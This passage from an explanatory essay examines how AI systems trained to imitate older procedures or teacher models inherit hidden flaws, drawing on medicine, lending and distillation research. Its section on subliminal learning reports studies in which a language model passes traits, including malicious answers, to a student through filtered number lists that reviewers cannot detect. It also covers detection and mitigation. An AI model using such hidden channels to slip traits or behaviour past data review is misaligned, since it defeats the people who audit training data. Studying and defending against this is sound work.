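The engineers knew why the table discouraged early all-clears, but often nobody knows why an old procedure is so careful. The usual argument for keeping the habit anyway is a version of Chesterton's fence, G. K. Chesterton's advice to reformers not to remove a fence until they know why someone put it there. The argument assumes that the habit has survived, that it survived for a reason, and that the reason still holds.

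Running a boiler at 160 degrees for twenty years without an accident is good evidence that 160 is safe, but not that 170 is dangerous, because nobody has run the boiler at 170. The safety record may also have depended on more than the temperature. If the operator listened for odd noises and shut the boiler down twice a year, an AI system that copies the temperature setting but not the listening is following a new procedure with no safety record.

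The second premise, that habits survive because they are useful, is weaker. A useless habit can survive because it does little harm, or because nobody has tried anything else. It can also survive because it protects people from blame. An operator who wrecks a boiler will probably lose the job, but one who wastes some of its capacity every day may never hear about it. Operators in that position will keep wide margins whether or not the boiler needs them.

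The third premise can fail in either direction. If the company has since replaced the part that failed at 180 with one that lasts to 220, most of the margin is now unnecessary. Conditions can also get harder, which makes the old margin too small. Keeping a habit because it has always worked gives no protection against the kind of change that affected the reactor copies.

### Harm that doctors never let happen

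Medicine provides the strongest support for the second premise. A *contraindication* is a reason not to give a patient a treatment. If doctors always respect it, their records contain no examples of the harm it prevents. *Policy Learning With Observational Data* (Langevin, 2026) studies hepatitis C treatments in patients who also have HIV, where the drugs for the two infections may interact. If the doctors had avoided every dangerous combination, a policy learned from their records could look optimal and still make patients worse off.

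Suppose drug A cures 95 per cent of patients and drug B cures 90 per cent. Doctors gave some ordinary patients A and others B, but they gave only B to 100 patients taking an HIV drug that reacts badly with A. The records therefore contain no evidence that A works differently for these 100, and a model trained on those records to predict cures recommends A for everyone. Giving the 100 patients A instead of B would cure about five more of them, but if A seriously injures one in five, it would also injure 20.

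An analyst might foresee this if the file lists the HIV drug, because the records would then show that none of the 100 patients received A. They wouldn't show why, but the analyst could infer that the doctors were avoiding something. A behavioural clone would keep giving these patients B, so in this case copying the decisions is safer than learning from the outcomes.

If the file doesn't list the HIV drug, the 100 patients look like all the others. A clone that follows the majority then gives them A and harms them, as it would harm the patients with unrecorded liver trouble in the section on random error. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) expects both problems with statins, which lower cholesterol. Clinicians who follow the same guideline leave little variation to learn from, and many of their reasons aren't recorded.

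### Departing from the old policy only where there are data

*Safe policy improvement* starts with a copy of the old policy and changes it only where the records contain good evidence that a change would help. In the simplest version, an analyst sets a minimum number of past cases, say 50. The new policy may then use a treatment more often for a given kind of patient only if at least 50 such patients have received it. The 100 patients with a recorded interaction would stay on B, because none of them has received A.

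Another approach adjusts the old policy's probabilities instead of setting a cut-off. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) covers situations in which some patients have no chance of receiving a treatment. If $p$ is the probability that a doctor gives the treatment to a certain kind of patient, the new probability is

$$q = \frac{\delta p}{\delta p + 1 - p}$$

where $\delta$ is the factor by which the odds change. With $\delta = 4$, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.5. But if $p$ is zero, $q$ is zero whatever the value of $\delta$, so the new policy never gives a treatment that doctors never gave.

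Both methods fail if the contraindication is missing from the file. There appear to be 700 patients just like the 100 who received A and did well, so the minimum of 50 is no obstacle. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) tackles this problem by assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts could have influenced the doctors, then looking for a policy that does at least as well as the old one even in the worst case within that limit. This gives protection when hidden facts only made doctors more or less likely to treat. But a strict contraindication reduces the odds of treatment to zero, which no finite limit allows for.

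If doctors always obey a contraindication but never record it, neither copying their decisions nor these more careful methods will preserve it, so someone has to ask the doctors which contraindications they follow.

### Caution that is only waste

Safe policy improvement also preserves a pointless habit as firmly as a vital one, because the records contain no cases without the habit, whether or not it matters. If the doctors' fear of drug A was unfounded, the 100 patients would go on receiving the less effective drug indefinitely.

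Some caution is clearly harmful. Langevin cites research on patients with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of stroke. Many of them don't get warfarin, which prevents clots, because doctors worry too much about bleeding. A system trained on those doctors' decisions would keep the risk of bleeding low but leave the risk of stroke too high. Collision warnings on airliners have a milder version of the problem. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the current system often gives false alarms, which add to pilots' workload.

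Langevin's results suggest that some existing treatment was wasteful. One group of patients had about an 80 per cent chance of clearing hepatitis C without treatment, and the drugs had no clear effect on them. Allocating the drugs differently among the treated patients could have saved 2.5 to 4.5 million Canadian dollars and improved health overall. These estimates come from the same kind of records that can't show a strict contraindication, so they support questioning the doctors' habits more than overruling them.

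The argument for keeping an unexplained safety margin is strongest when it rests on costs and not only on the fact that the margin has survived. Suppose running the boiler at 160 degrees instead of 170 costs 2,000 a year in lost output, and a failure would cost 500,000. Keeping the margin is worthwhile if the chance of a failure at 170 is more than 0.4 per cent a year. Someone who knows only that a careful operator chose 160 could easily put the chance higher. But if the manufacturer would settle the question for a fee of 1,000, the company should pay it before training an AI system to imitate the operator.

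The same calculation does not favor caution in general. Giving warfarin and withholding it both carry serious dangers, and a doctor who withholds it for no good reason risks the patient's life.

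## Copying an older AI model

Developers can query an older AI model for as long as someone runs it, whereas a human expert may retire before anyone asks about a particular decision. In distillation, the older model is the teacher and the new model is the student. The developer can buy as many labels from the teacher as the budget allows, for any situation, including those the partly trained student reaches. This makes DAgger practical, even though it needed tens of thousands of expert labels in one robot task. The developer can often read the teacher's probabilities too. A model can output a 0.7 probability of approval for a single loan application, whereas a developer would need many files to learn that a bank's officers approve that kind of applicant 70 per cent of the time.

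Having an older model label more cases adds no evidence about real outcomes. The lender in the section on credit scoring had approved nobody in its low band, and a logistic regression trained on its loans predicted a repayment rate of about 46 per cent there. If a developer invented a million low-band applicants and had that model label them, a student model trained on the labels would learn the 46 per cent figure very precisely, but nobody would know whether it was correct.

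Unlike two loan officers, the teacher and student can also have started out identical. Developers usually train a large *base model* on a lot of text and then fine-tune it for particular purposes, so two fine-tuned models often started from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### Students that outperform their teachers

In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. They fine-tuned a strong model (the student) using only labels from a weaker one (the teacher), and the student outperformed the teacher. They called this *weak-to-strong generalization*. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) reports that a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

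The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, write as

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{R_T - R_{T2S}}{R_T - R_S}$$

Here $R_T$ is the teacher's error, $R_{T2S}$ is the error of the student trained on the teacher's labels, and $R_S$ is the error the same student would have had with correct labels. If these are 40, 25 and 10 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between $R_T$ and $R_S$.

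A model of a human judge can outperform the judge by being more consistent, but a strong student model also has knowledge from its earlier training. A good deal of later theory examines how the student handles the teacher's mistakes. The main finding, as Li and Cai (2026) summarize it in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, is that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

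Suppose a teacher model predicts each loan applicant's chance of repaying, and its errors have two parts. The first is typically 10 points in either direction and can't be predicted from the student's inputs. The second is a simple rule that subtracts 15 points for every self-employed applicant, and a fifth of applicants are self-employed. The teacher's mean squared error is $10^2 + 0.2 \times 15^2 = 145$. With enough of the teacher's labels, the student averages out the first part and learns the second exactly, because its inputs include employment status. Its mean squared error is 45, less than a third of the teacher's, but it still scores every self-employed applicant 15 points too low.

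For a student that fits the best linear model it can, the theory is exact. Let $e$ be the teacher's error, $Pe$ the part of it that the student can represent and $Qe$ the rest. Let $A$ be the error the student would have even with correct labels. With double bars for average squared size,

$$\text{teacher: } \lVert Pe\rVert^2 + \lVert Qe\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } A + \lVert Pe\rVert^2$$

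The student outperforms the older model when $\lVert Qe\rVert^2$ is larger than $A$. In the example, $\lVert Pe\rVert^2$ is 45, $\lVert Qe\rVert^2$ is 100 and $A$ is zero.

An officer may decide the same case differently on Monday and Friday, but many models give the same applicant the same score every time. Their errors count as random noise only when the student can't express the pattern behind them. A student built like the teacher may be able to express it, and then an unlimited supply of labels does harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that in linear regression, a student with exactly the teacher's design can still outperform the teacher, but only if the number of labels falls in the right range. It takes 1,000 labels to determine a teacher with 1,000 weights, and a student given that many reproduces the teacher, mistakes included. With fewer labels, the student learns only a partial copy,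 which may keep more of the signal than of the noise.

A large study of distillation in language models found that, beyond some point, more teacher labels drove the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

### The most accurate teacher may not be the best

A second teacher in the loan example has no random error, but it takes 20 points off the scores of all applicants under 30, who are a quarter of the total.

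| Teacher's errors | Teacher's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random, plus 15 points off for the self-employed | 145 | 45 |
| 20 points off for applicants under 30 | 100 | 100 |

Choosing a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. Li and Cai prove that when a student learns from several teachers, weighting them by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the student's error above the unavoidable minimum.

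The developer also can't find the best teacher by comparing answers on unlabelled cases. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each teacher and each student gives the same answers in both, and only the correct answers differ. A student of the first teacher is better than that teacher in one situation and worse in the other. The developer can identify the best teacher using correct answers for some of the cases. The number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student. The proofs cover linear learners and squared error. Fine-tuning a large network is not linear, so the formulas won't apply exactly, but a simple wrong rule is presumably at least as easy for a large network to learn as for a linear learner.

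### Shortcuts passed from teacher to student

Real teacher models often learn a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in their training data that doesn't hold in general. In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can classify most of the images correctly from the background alone. The pattern fails in 5 per cent of the training images.

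Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied students of such teachers, using four image collections and up to ten pairs of models. In their theory, the student's performance depends heavily on the share of images that break the pattern, which they call the minority group. If this share is the same in the teacher's training data and the student's images, the student outperforms the teacher once it has enough labels. The advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares. If the minority group makes up 40 per cent of the teacher's data and 10 per cent of the student's, and the groups are different enough, the student can perform worse than its teacher however many labels it gets.

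The experiments agreed, including on a result that surprised the researchers. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student a more balanced set of images reduced the student's advantage. This makes sense because the teacher supplies the labels. A teacher that has seen few waterbirds on land labels them badly, so a student with more of those images gets more bad labels.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the cases it was most confident about. They also replaced the usual loss with

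$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary logarithmic loss, which is about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. With $q = 1$ it is only 0.99, so the student pays less for confidently disagreeing with its teacher. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, data and settings, by between 4 and 12 per cent on average depending on the collection. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 21 per cent.

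When the teacher was biased and the student's images were balanced, part of the gain came from dropping minority images, because the teacher was less often confident about them. Dropping them helps if the teacher labels them badly. A bank that used the same method would train its new model on fewer of the applicants its old model judged least accurately, and it would still lack correct labels for them.

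### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All the errors so far were errors in the task the teacher was labelling. In July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that a student can also pick up a trait that has nothing to do with its training data. Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The basic experiment runs as follows:

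1. Give a language model a standing instruction such as "You love owls." This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, it might add 654, 823, 571.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same starting model on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

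The student often said "owl". According to a summary from Nature Asia, students of a misaligned teacher also produced harmful output, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu and Dong) measured the effect in two open models. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the trait before and after training on the numbers.

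| Trait | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 |
| Prefers cats | 1.7 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3 | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prefers tigers | 7.9 | 16.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Prefers whales | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Gives malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The animal results varied widely between training runs. In Qwen, the standard deviation was 30 percentage points for whales, compared with 2.4 points for malicious answers.

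The original researchers acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to a skill. One copy of a model learned to count letters in words and then answered ordinary instructions. A second copy, trained on those answers, got better at counting letters. A control model, trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training, stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6 per cent.

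### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model. In the second Liu et al. study, which used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the owl preference reached 7 to 29 per cent when teacher and student were the same model and at most about 2 per cent when they were different. The rate of malicious answers stayed below 1 per cent whenever the models were different.

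Part of the reason is a piece of theory that Cloud and colleagues developed, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the starting weights $\theta_0$ to the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$. If the change is small, the teacher's output on an input $x$ differs from the starting model's by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight. Now a student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. It moves by $\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

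$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This holds for any input, including a list of numbers, so the step never moves the student against the overall direction of the teacher's change. If that change includes a liking for owls, the student may well pick up some of it. A student with different starting weights has a different $J_x$, so nothing guarantees that its step will overlap with the teacher's change.

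In the owl experiment, however, the teacher's weights are unchanged and only its instructions differ. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain that case. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list to them, a *steering vector*, can shift the model's behaviour. The team computed the average difference between the activations with the owl-type instruction and with a neutral one. They then tested whether that single vector carries the trait:

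- When they left the instruction in place but removed the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students hardly picked up the trait.
- When they removed the instruction and added the vector, students did pick it up.
- Training gave the student a vector of its own that pointed in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the trait.

The vector has some effects that a reader can understand, such as more talk of owls, and others peculiar to one model, such as slightly different choices of numbers. Filtering removes only the first kind. A student with the same internals can reduce its loss on the numbers by acquiring the vector, which also makes it talk more about owls. This also explains why some traits do not transfer. Among 16 animals, preferences did not transfer for the four that the vector couldn't make the model prefer (raccoons,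 rabbits, giraffes and frogs).

As Blank and colleagues say, the vector doesn't account for the whole effect. In their experiments, the effect required a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. They probably overstated this requirement, because *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that training all the weights also transfers a trait, but takes far more data.

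### Transfer between different models

A shared base model is not strictly necessary either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models whose training histories are public. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every student of an unbiased teacher (the controls). In the table, "initial weights" are a model's random weights before any training.

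| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
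| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out the students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. But in one trial with different initial weights and data order, the preference rose by 61 points.

Preferences transfer between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher model that prefers, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the country. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which probably explain the transfer.

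### How well mitigations work

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised the student model for departing from the starting model's word probabilities. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then faded to zero. They tested it on five student models, each trained on answers to school mathematics problems from a teacher model with a favourite animal. Ordinary training raised the student's probability of naming that animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and the penalty cut this increase to 0.9 points. The students' mathematics scores rose by an average of 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, although the penalty lowered one model's score by 7.3 points. Applying the penalty late, paraphrasing the questions and freezing the model's early layers all worked less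 well.

The method in the second Liu et al. paper penalised only movement in the direction of a particular trait. In Qwen, this cut the owl preference from 30.7 to 1.7 per cent and malicious answers from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. A general penalty that suppressed malicious answers equally well lowered accuracy by about 12 points. But the developer has to name the trait beforehand, and may not think of the dangerous ones.

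Feng and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the success of a general penalty. They found that restricting the student usually strengthens the transfer. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with all its weights free to change named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest possible adapter did so 87 per cent of the time. Penalising the size of the weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as did adding more data. In an experiment with preference data, a stronger pull towards the starting model's outputs did too.

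One difference is that Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setting, so they measured something close to the worst case. They also suspect that transfer peaks at some level of restriction that depends on the trait. If so, a strong early penalty may be past the peak and a mild one close to it. Nobody has tested this directly, so developers can't yet assume that gentle fine-tuning keeps a teacher's traits out. Using a teacher from an unrelated model family is more likely to keep them out when the training data is something like numbers, but not when it is ordinary text.

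### What a reader of the training data could find

| Flaw in the teacher | Could a reader find it? |
|---|---|
| Random error in the labels | Yes, by checking a sample against correct answers |
| A simple wrong rule | Yes, with correct answers for the affected group |
| Reliance on a shortcut | Only if the data include cases that break the pattern |
| Guesses about cases the teacher never learned | No, because a guess looks like any other label |
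| A preference that leaves traces in ordinary text | Often |
| A preference carried by numbers | No, but a computer search may |

The numbers contain some evidence of the teacher's bias. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in a list with a random draw that kept only the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers. In the Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer survived. Someone with lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could therefore notice that some numbers were too common, but could not tell that this reflected a preference for owls.

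Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to identify the trait from the numbers. Their method searches for the instruction that makes the original model most likely to write the data. In theory, the teacher's own instruction is the best possible fit, for the same reason that an ideal behavioural clone matches its source's frequencies. The program first fits a string of artificial "words" in place of the instruction. It then asks the model to put that string into plain language and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. One recovered instruction described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

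Two Llama models barely picked up the animal preferences in ordinary training, but the search usually recovered the preferences from their training data, and the same models acquired them after a change in the training method. A harmless student is therefore poor evidence that its training data are clean. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that they could also identify the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone.

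Hu and colleagues tested only data deliberately built to carry a trait. A single recovered instruction may describe only the most prominent effect, and it can contain invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in an instruction meant to capture flattery. For the number lists, they also searched with the same model that had written the lists. A developer who buys training data without knowing which model produced it may not be able to do that.

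## What later fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Developers seldom leave a copy as it is after its first training. A bank might train its copy further on newer loan files, or reward it for approving people who repay. Such fine-tuning can remove an inherited flaw if three conditions hold:

1. The new training signal disagrees with the old decision.
2. The model tries the alternative, or someone supplies examples of it.
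3. The model's inputs contain what it needs to tell the cases apart.

### How each condition fails

Updating a system with newer data does not remove a bias if the data come from the same biased source. If St George's medical school had updated its admissions program every year with the panel's latest gradings, and the panel had kept marking down women and people with non-European names, each update would have preserved the penalties.

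Rewards can't correct a model's choice if the model never tries the alternative. Suppose the lender that approved nobody in its low band rewards its copy for every repaid loan. If the copy also refuses everyone in that band, it never gets a reward that would reveal a wrong refusal. The bank could lend to a few of these people at random, at some cost. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a position it can't continue from. Sometimes an expert can supply the alternative instead, as in DAgger.

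Fine-tuning on outcomes doesn't supply missing inputs. Some of the applicants with identical records had court judgments that the data set left out. Fine-tuning on the group's outcomes would teach the copy the correct average repayment rate, but the copy still couldn't identify which applicants to refuse.

### How far a reward can move a copy

Even when all three conditions hold, the correction can be too weak. Developers of language models often fine-tune with a *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers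 that exploit those mistakes.

Here the starting model is the copy. Write $\pi_0(a)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$ in some situation, $r(a)$ for the reward and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty. Training looks for new probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first section, now measuring the distance from the copy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves the problem in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so add a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

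$$r(a) - \lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(a) = \log \pi_0(a) + r(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant, and therefore

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique and traces the formula back through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

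With only two actions, the formula multiplies the copy's odds of choosing one of them by $e^{\Delta/\lambda}$, where $\Delta$ is that action's reward minus the other's. If a copy rejects 99 per cent of a group of applicants, its odds of accepting one are 1 to 99. When $\lambda$ is 0.1 and accepting earns 0.2 more than rejecting, those odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which brings the acceptance rate to about 7 per cent. Longer training won't raise it further, because 7 per cent is the optimum. Accepting everyone would earn an extra 0.2 per applicant but incur a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or 0.46.

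Even odds require an advantage of $0.1 \times \ln 99$, or about 0.46. If the bank always takes the copy's more likely answer, it will keep rejecting the whole group until the advantage exceeds that.

The obvious response is to reduce the penalty:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Acceptance rate with a reward advantage of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 35.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% |

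But the formula works the same way whether the reward is right or wrong. Suppose the copy also accepts 1 per cent of a second group, whose members really are bad risks, and the reward model mistakenly scores accepting them 0.2 higher than rejecting them. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, the bank ends up accepting 99.6 per cent of them too.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts another problem when answers are scored only as right or wrong. In theory, a small penalty should leave a language model producing all the right answers in their original proportions, but in practice a network may be unable to represent that mixture and can much more easily learn to repeat one right answer. As the penalty shrinks, the model is likely to keep producing fewer of the right answers.

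If the copy gives an action zero probability, no setting of $\lambda$ can restore it, because zero times anything is zero. Neural networks rarely produce an exact zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect when fine-tuning uses decisions sampled from the model. A copy that accepts one applicant in a million has about a 1 per cent chance of accepting anyone in 10,000 decisions.

The same property has a benefit. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every action some probability, the optimum does too, so the model can't collapse onto one action. But for the same reason, this kind of training never quite eliminates a bad habit. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, an advantage of 0.92 for accepting would reduce the share of the group that the copy rejects from 99 per cent to 1 per cent.

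### Reward models inherit values too

So far the reward has come from outside the model trained to imitate. But developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a language model, and the reward model can inherit preferences from that base model.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every word in its vocabulary. The Llama-based models gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

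The difference was medium-sized (about 0.4 standard deviations). On average, the ten words with the highest rewards from the Gemma-based models included five about relationships and none about achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. The Gemma and Llama language models showed the same leanings before being trained as reward models.

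The ten models came from various developers, so differences in their training could have contributed to the gap. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of reward models, one on a small Llama model and one on a small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. When they used about 77,000 human preferences, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

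They also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences. More data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 preferences to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together. Even then, a gap remained between each of them and a model built on Qwen, a third family. A pair of reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, but that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

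The experiment is mainly useful as a measure of how long an inherited leaning can last. Preferring "love" to "freedom" is hardly a fault, and single-word answers are weak evidence of how a model would judge a long one. The leaning may have lasted because few of the human preferences had anything to do with love or freedom, so training on them did little to counter it. A developer who fine-tunes a Gemma model with a Gemma-based reward model may get the same leaning from two sources, since the penalty keeps the model near its starting point and the reward favours what was already there.

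### True and false features persist alike

*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) helps explain why training that starts from an old model can keep that model's mistakes. It is a theoretical analysis of a very simple network, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with each weight the product of two trainable numbers. Many sets of weights may fit the new data equally well, and the starting point influences which set the training finds.

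In the limit they study, training behaves as if it were minimising a total cost, with these costs for a weight of size $|\beta|$:

- $|\beta|$ if the old model ignored that input;
- zero if the old model used the input and the weight keeps its old sign;
- $2|\beta|$ if the old model used the input and the sign has changed.

Suppose a bank's old model gave a positive weight to income, which is useful, and a negative weight to a foreign birthplace, which is not. Fine-tuning can keep both weights without penalty, but it incurs a penalty for adding weight to rent payment records, which the old model ignored even though they would be useful.

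This bias saves a great deal of data when the old model was mostly right. If outcomes contain no random error, the number of cases needed to find the correct weights is proportional to about

$$s + f_0 + m\ln d$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $s$ the number that matter, $m$ the number of those that the old model missed or used with the wrong sign, and $f_0$ the number of irrelevant inputs it used. With 10,000 inputs of which 20 matter, starting from nothing gives $20 + 20 \times 9.2$, or about 204. If the old model already used 18 of the 20 correctly, the total falls to about 38. Ten irrelevant inputs raise it to 48, so inheriting a flawed model can still be much better than starting again.

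With enough data and no random error, fine-tuning removes the irrelevant inputs. But repayment, like most outcomes, is partly random, so training has to stop early to avoid fitting that randomness. Declèves and colleagues prove that with a suitable stopping rule, fine-tuning recovers every input that matters and adds no new irrelevant ones. It may still keep irrelevant inputs the old model used, and in general a larger sample doesn't guarantee their removal.

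This is less serious than it sounds, because the bound on the error in the weights also covers the irrelevant inputs, and quadrupling the data halves that bound. The weight on birthplace may never reach zero this way, but it should become small. Penalizing all the weights, with a lighter penalty for inherited inputs, can bring it to zero. However, the proofs assume a linear model with unrelated inputs, and in real files birthplace is related to many other facts.

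In large networks, fine-tuning can change a behaviour without undoing its cause. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) examines an edit that stopped language models from refusing harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning reversed 69 per cent of the edit's effect but almost none of the edit itself.

### Retraining only the last layer

Some inherited flaws take little retraining to fix. An image classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water, relies heavily on the background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that such a network has usually learned to recognise the birds too.

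On ordinary test images, a trained network's accuracy for the worst-served group (one type of bird on one type of background) was 73.8 per cent. When plain grey replaced the backgrounds, it rose to 93.7 per cent. Even for a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, accuracy rose from 38.4 to 94 per cent.

A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers have detected, so Kirichenko and colleagues discarded that layer and trained a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. The rest of the network stayed the same. They did this for two collections of images and two of text:

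| Task and misleading clue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour; sex | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Toxic comments; mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| Contradictory sentences; words such as "no" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

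These are large gains for a step that takes minutes on one processor. The average fell because the clue does help with most cases, and the average weights cases by how common they were in training.

The method succeeds because it meets all three conditions. The balanced images contradict the shortcut and supply cases where it fails, and the earlier layers already contain the information needed to replace it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case where the earlier layers didn't contain enough information. They made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and the network had to classify the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the answer and the bottom picture was a photograph, the network's internal features were no longer enough to recognize the photograph accurately, so a new last layer couldn't have fixed the problem.

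*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer helped only when it improved the balance between groups. Earlier studies had reported gains even with data as unbalanced as the original training set, which would have made balanced examples unnecessary. But some versions of the method indirectly give minority groups more weight by emphasizing the rarer answer or cases the first network got wrong.

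Last-layer retraining may work less well on medical data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on such data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst-served group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading clues. A lender would face a more basic difficulty, because it would need correct labels for a balanced sample and has none for the kinds of applicant it has always refused.

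### Reinforcement learning after imitation

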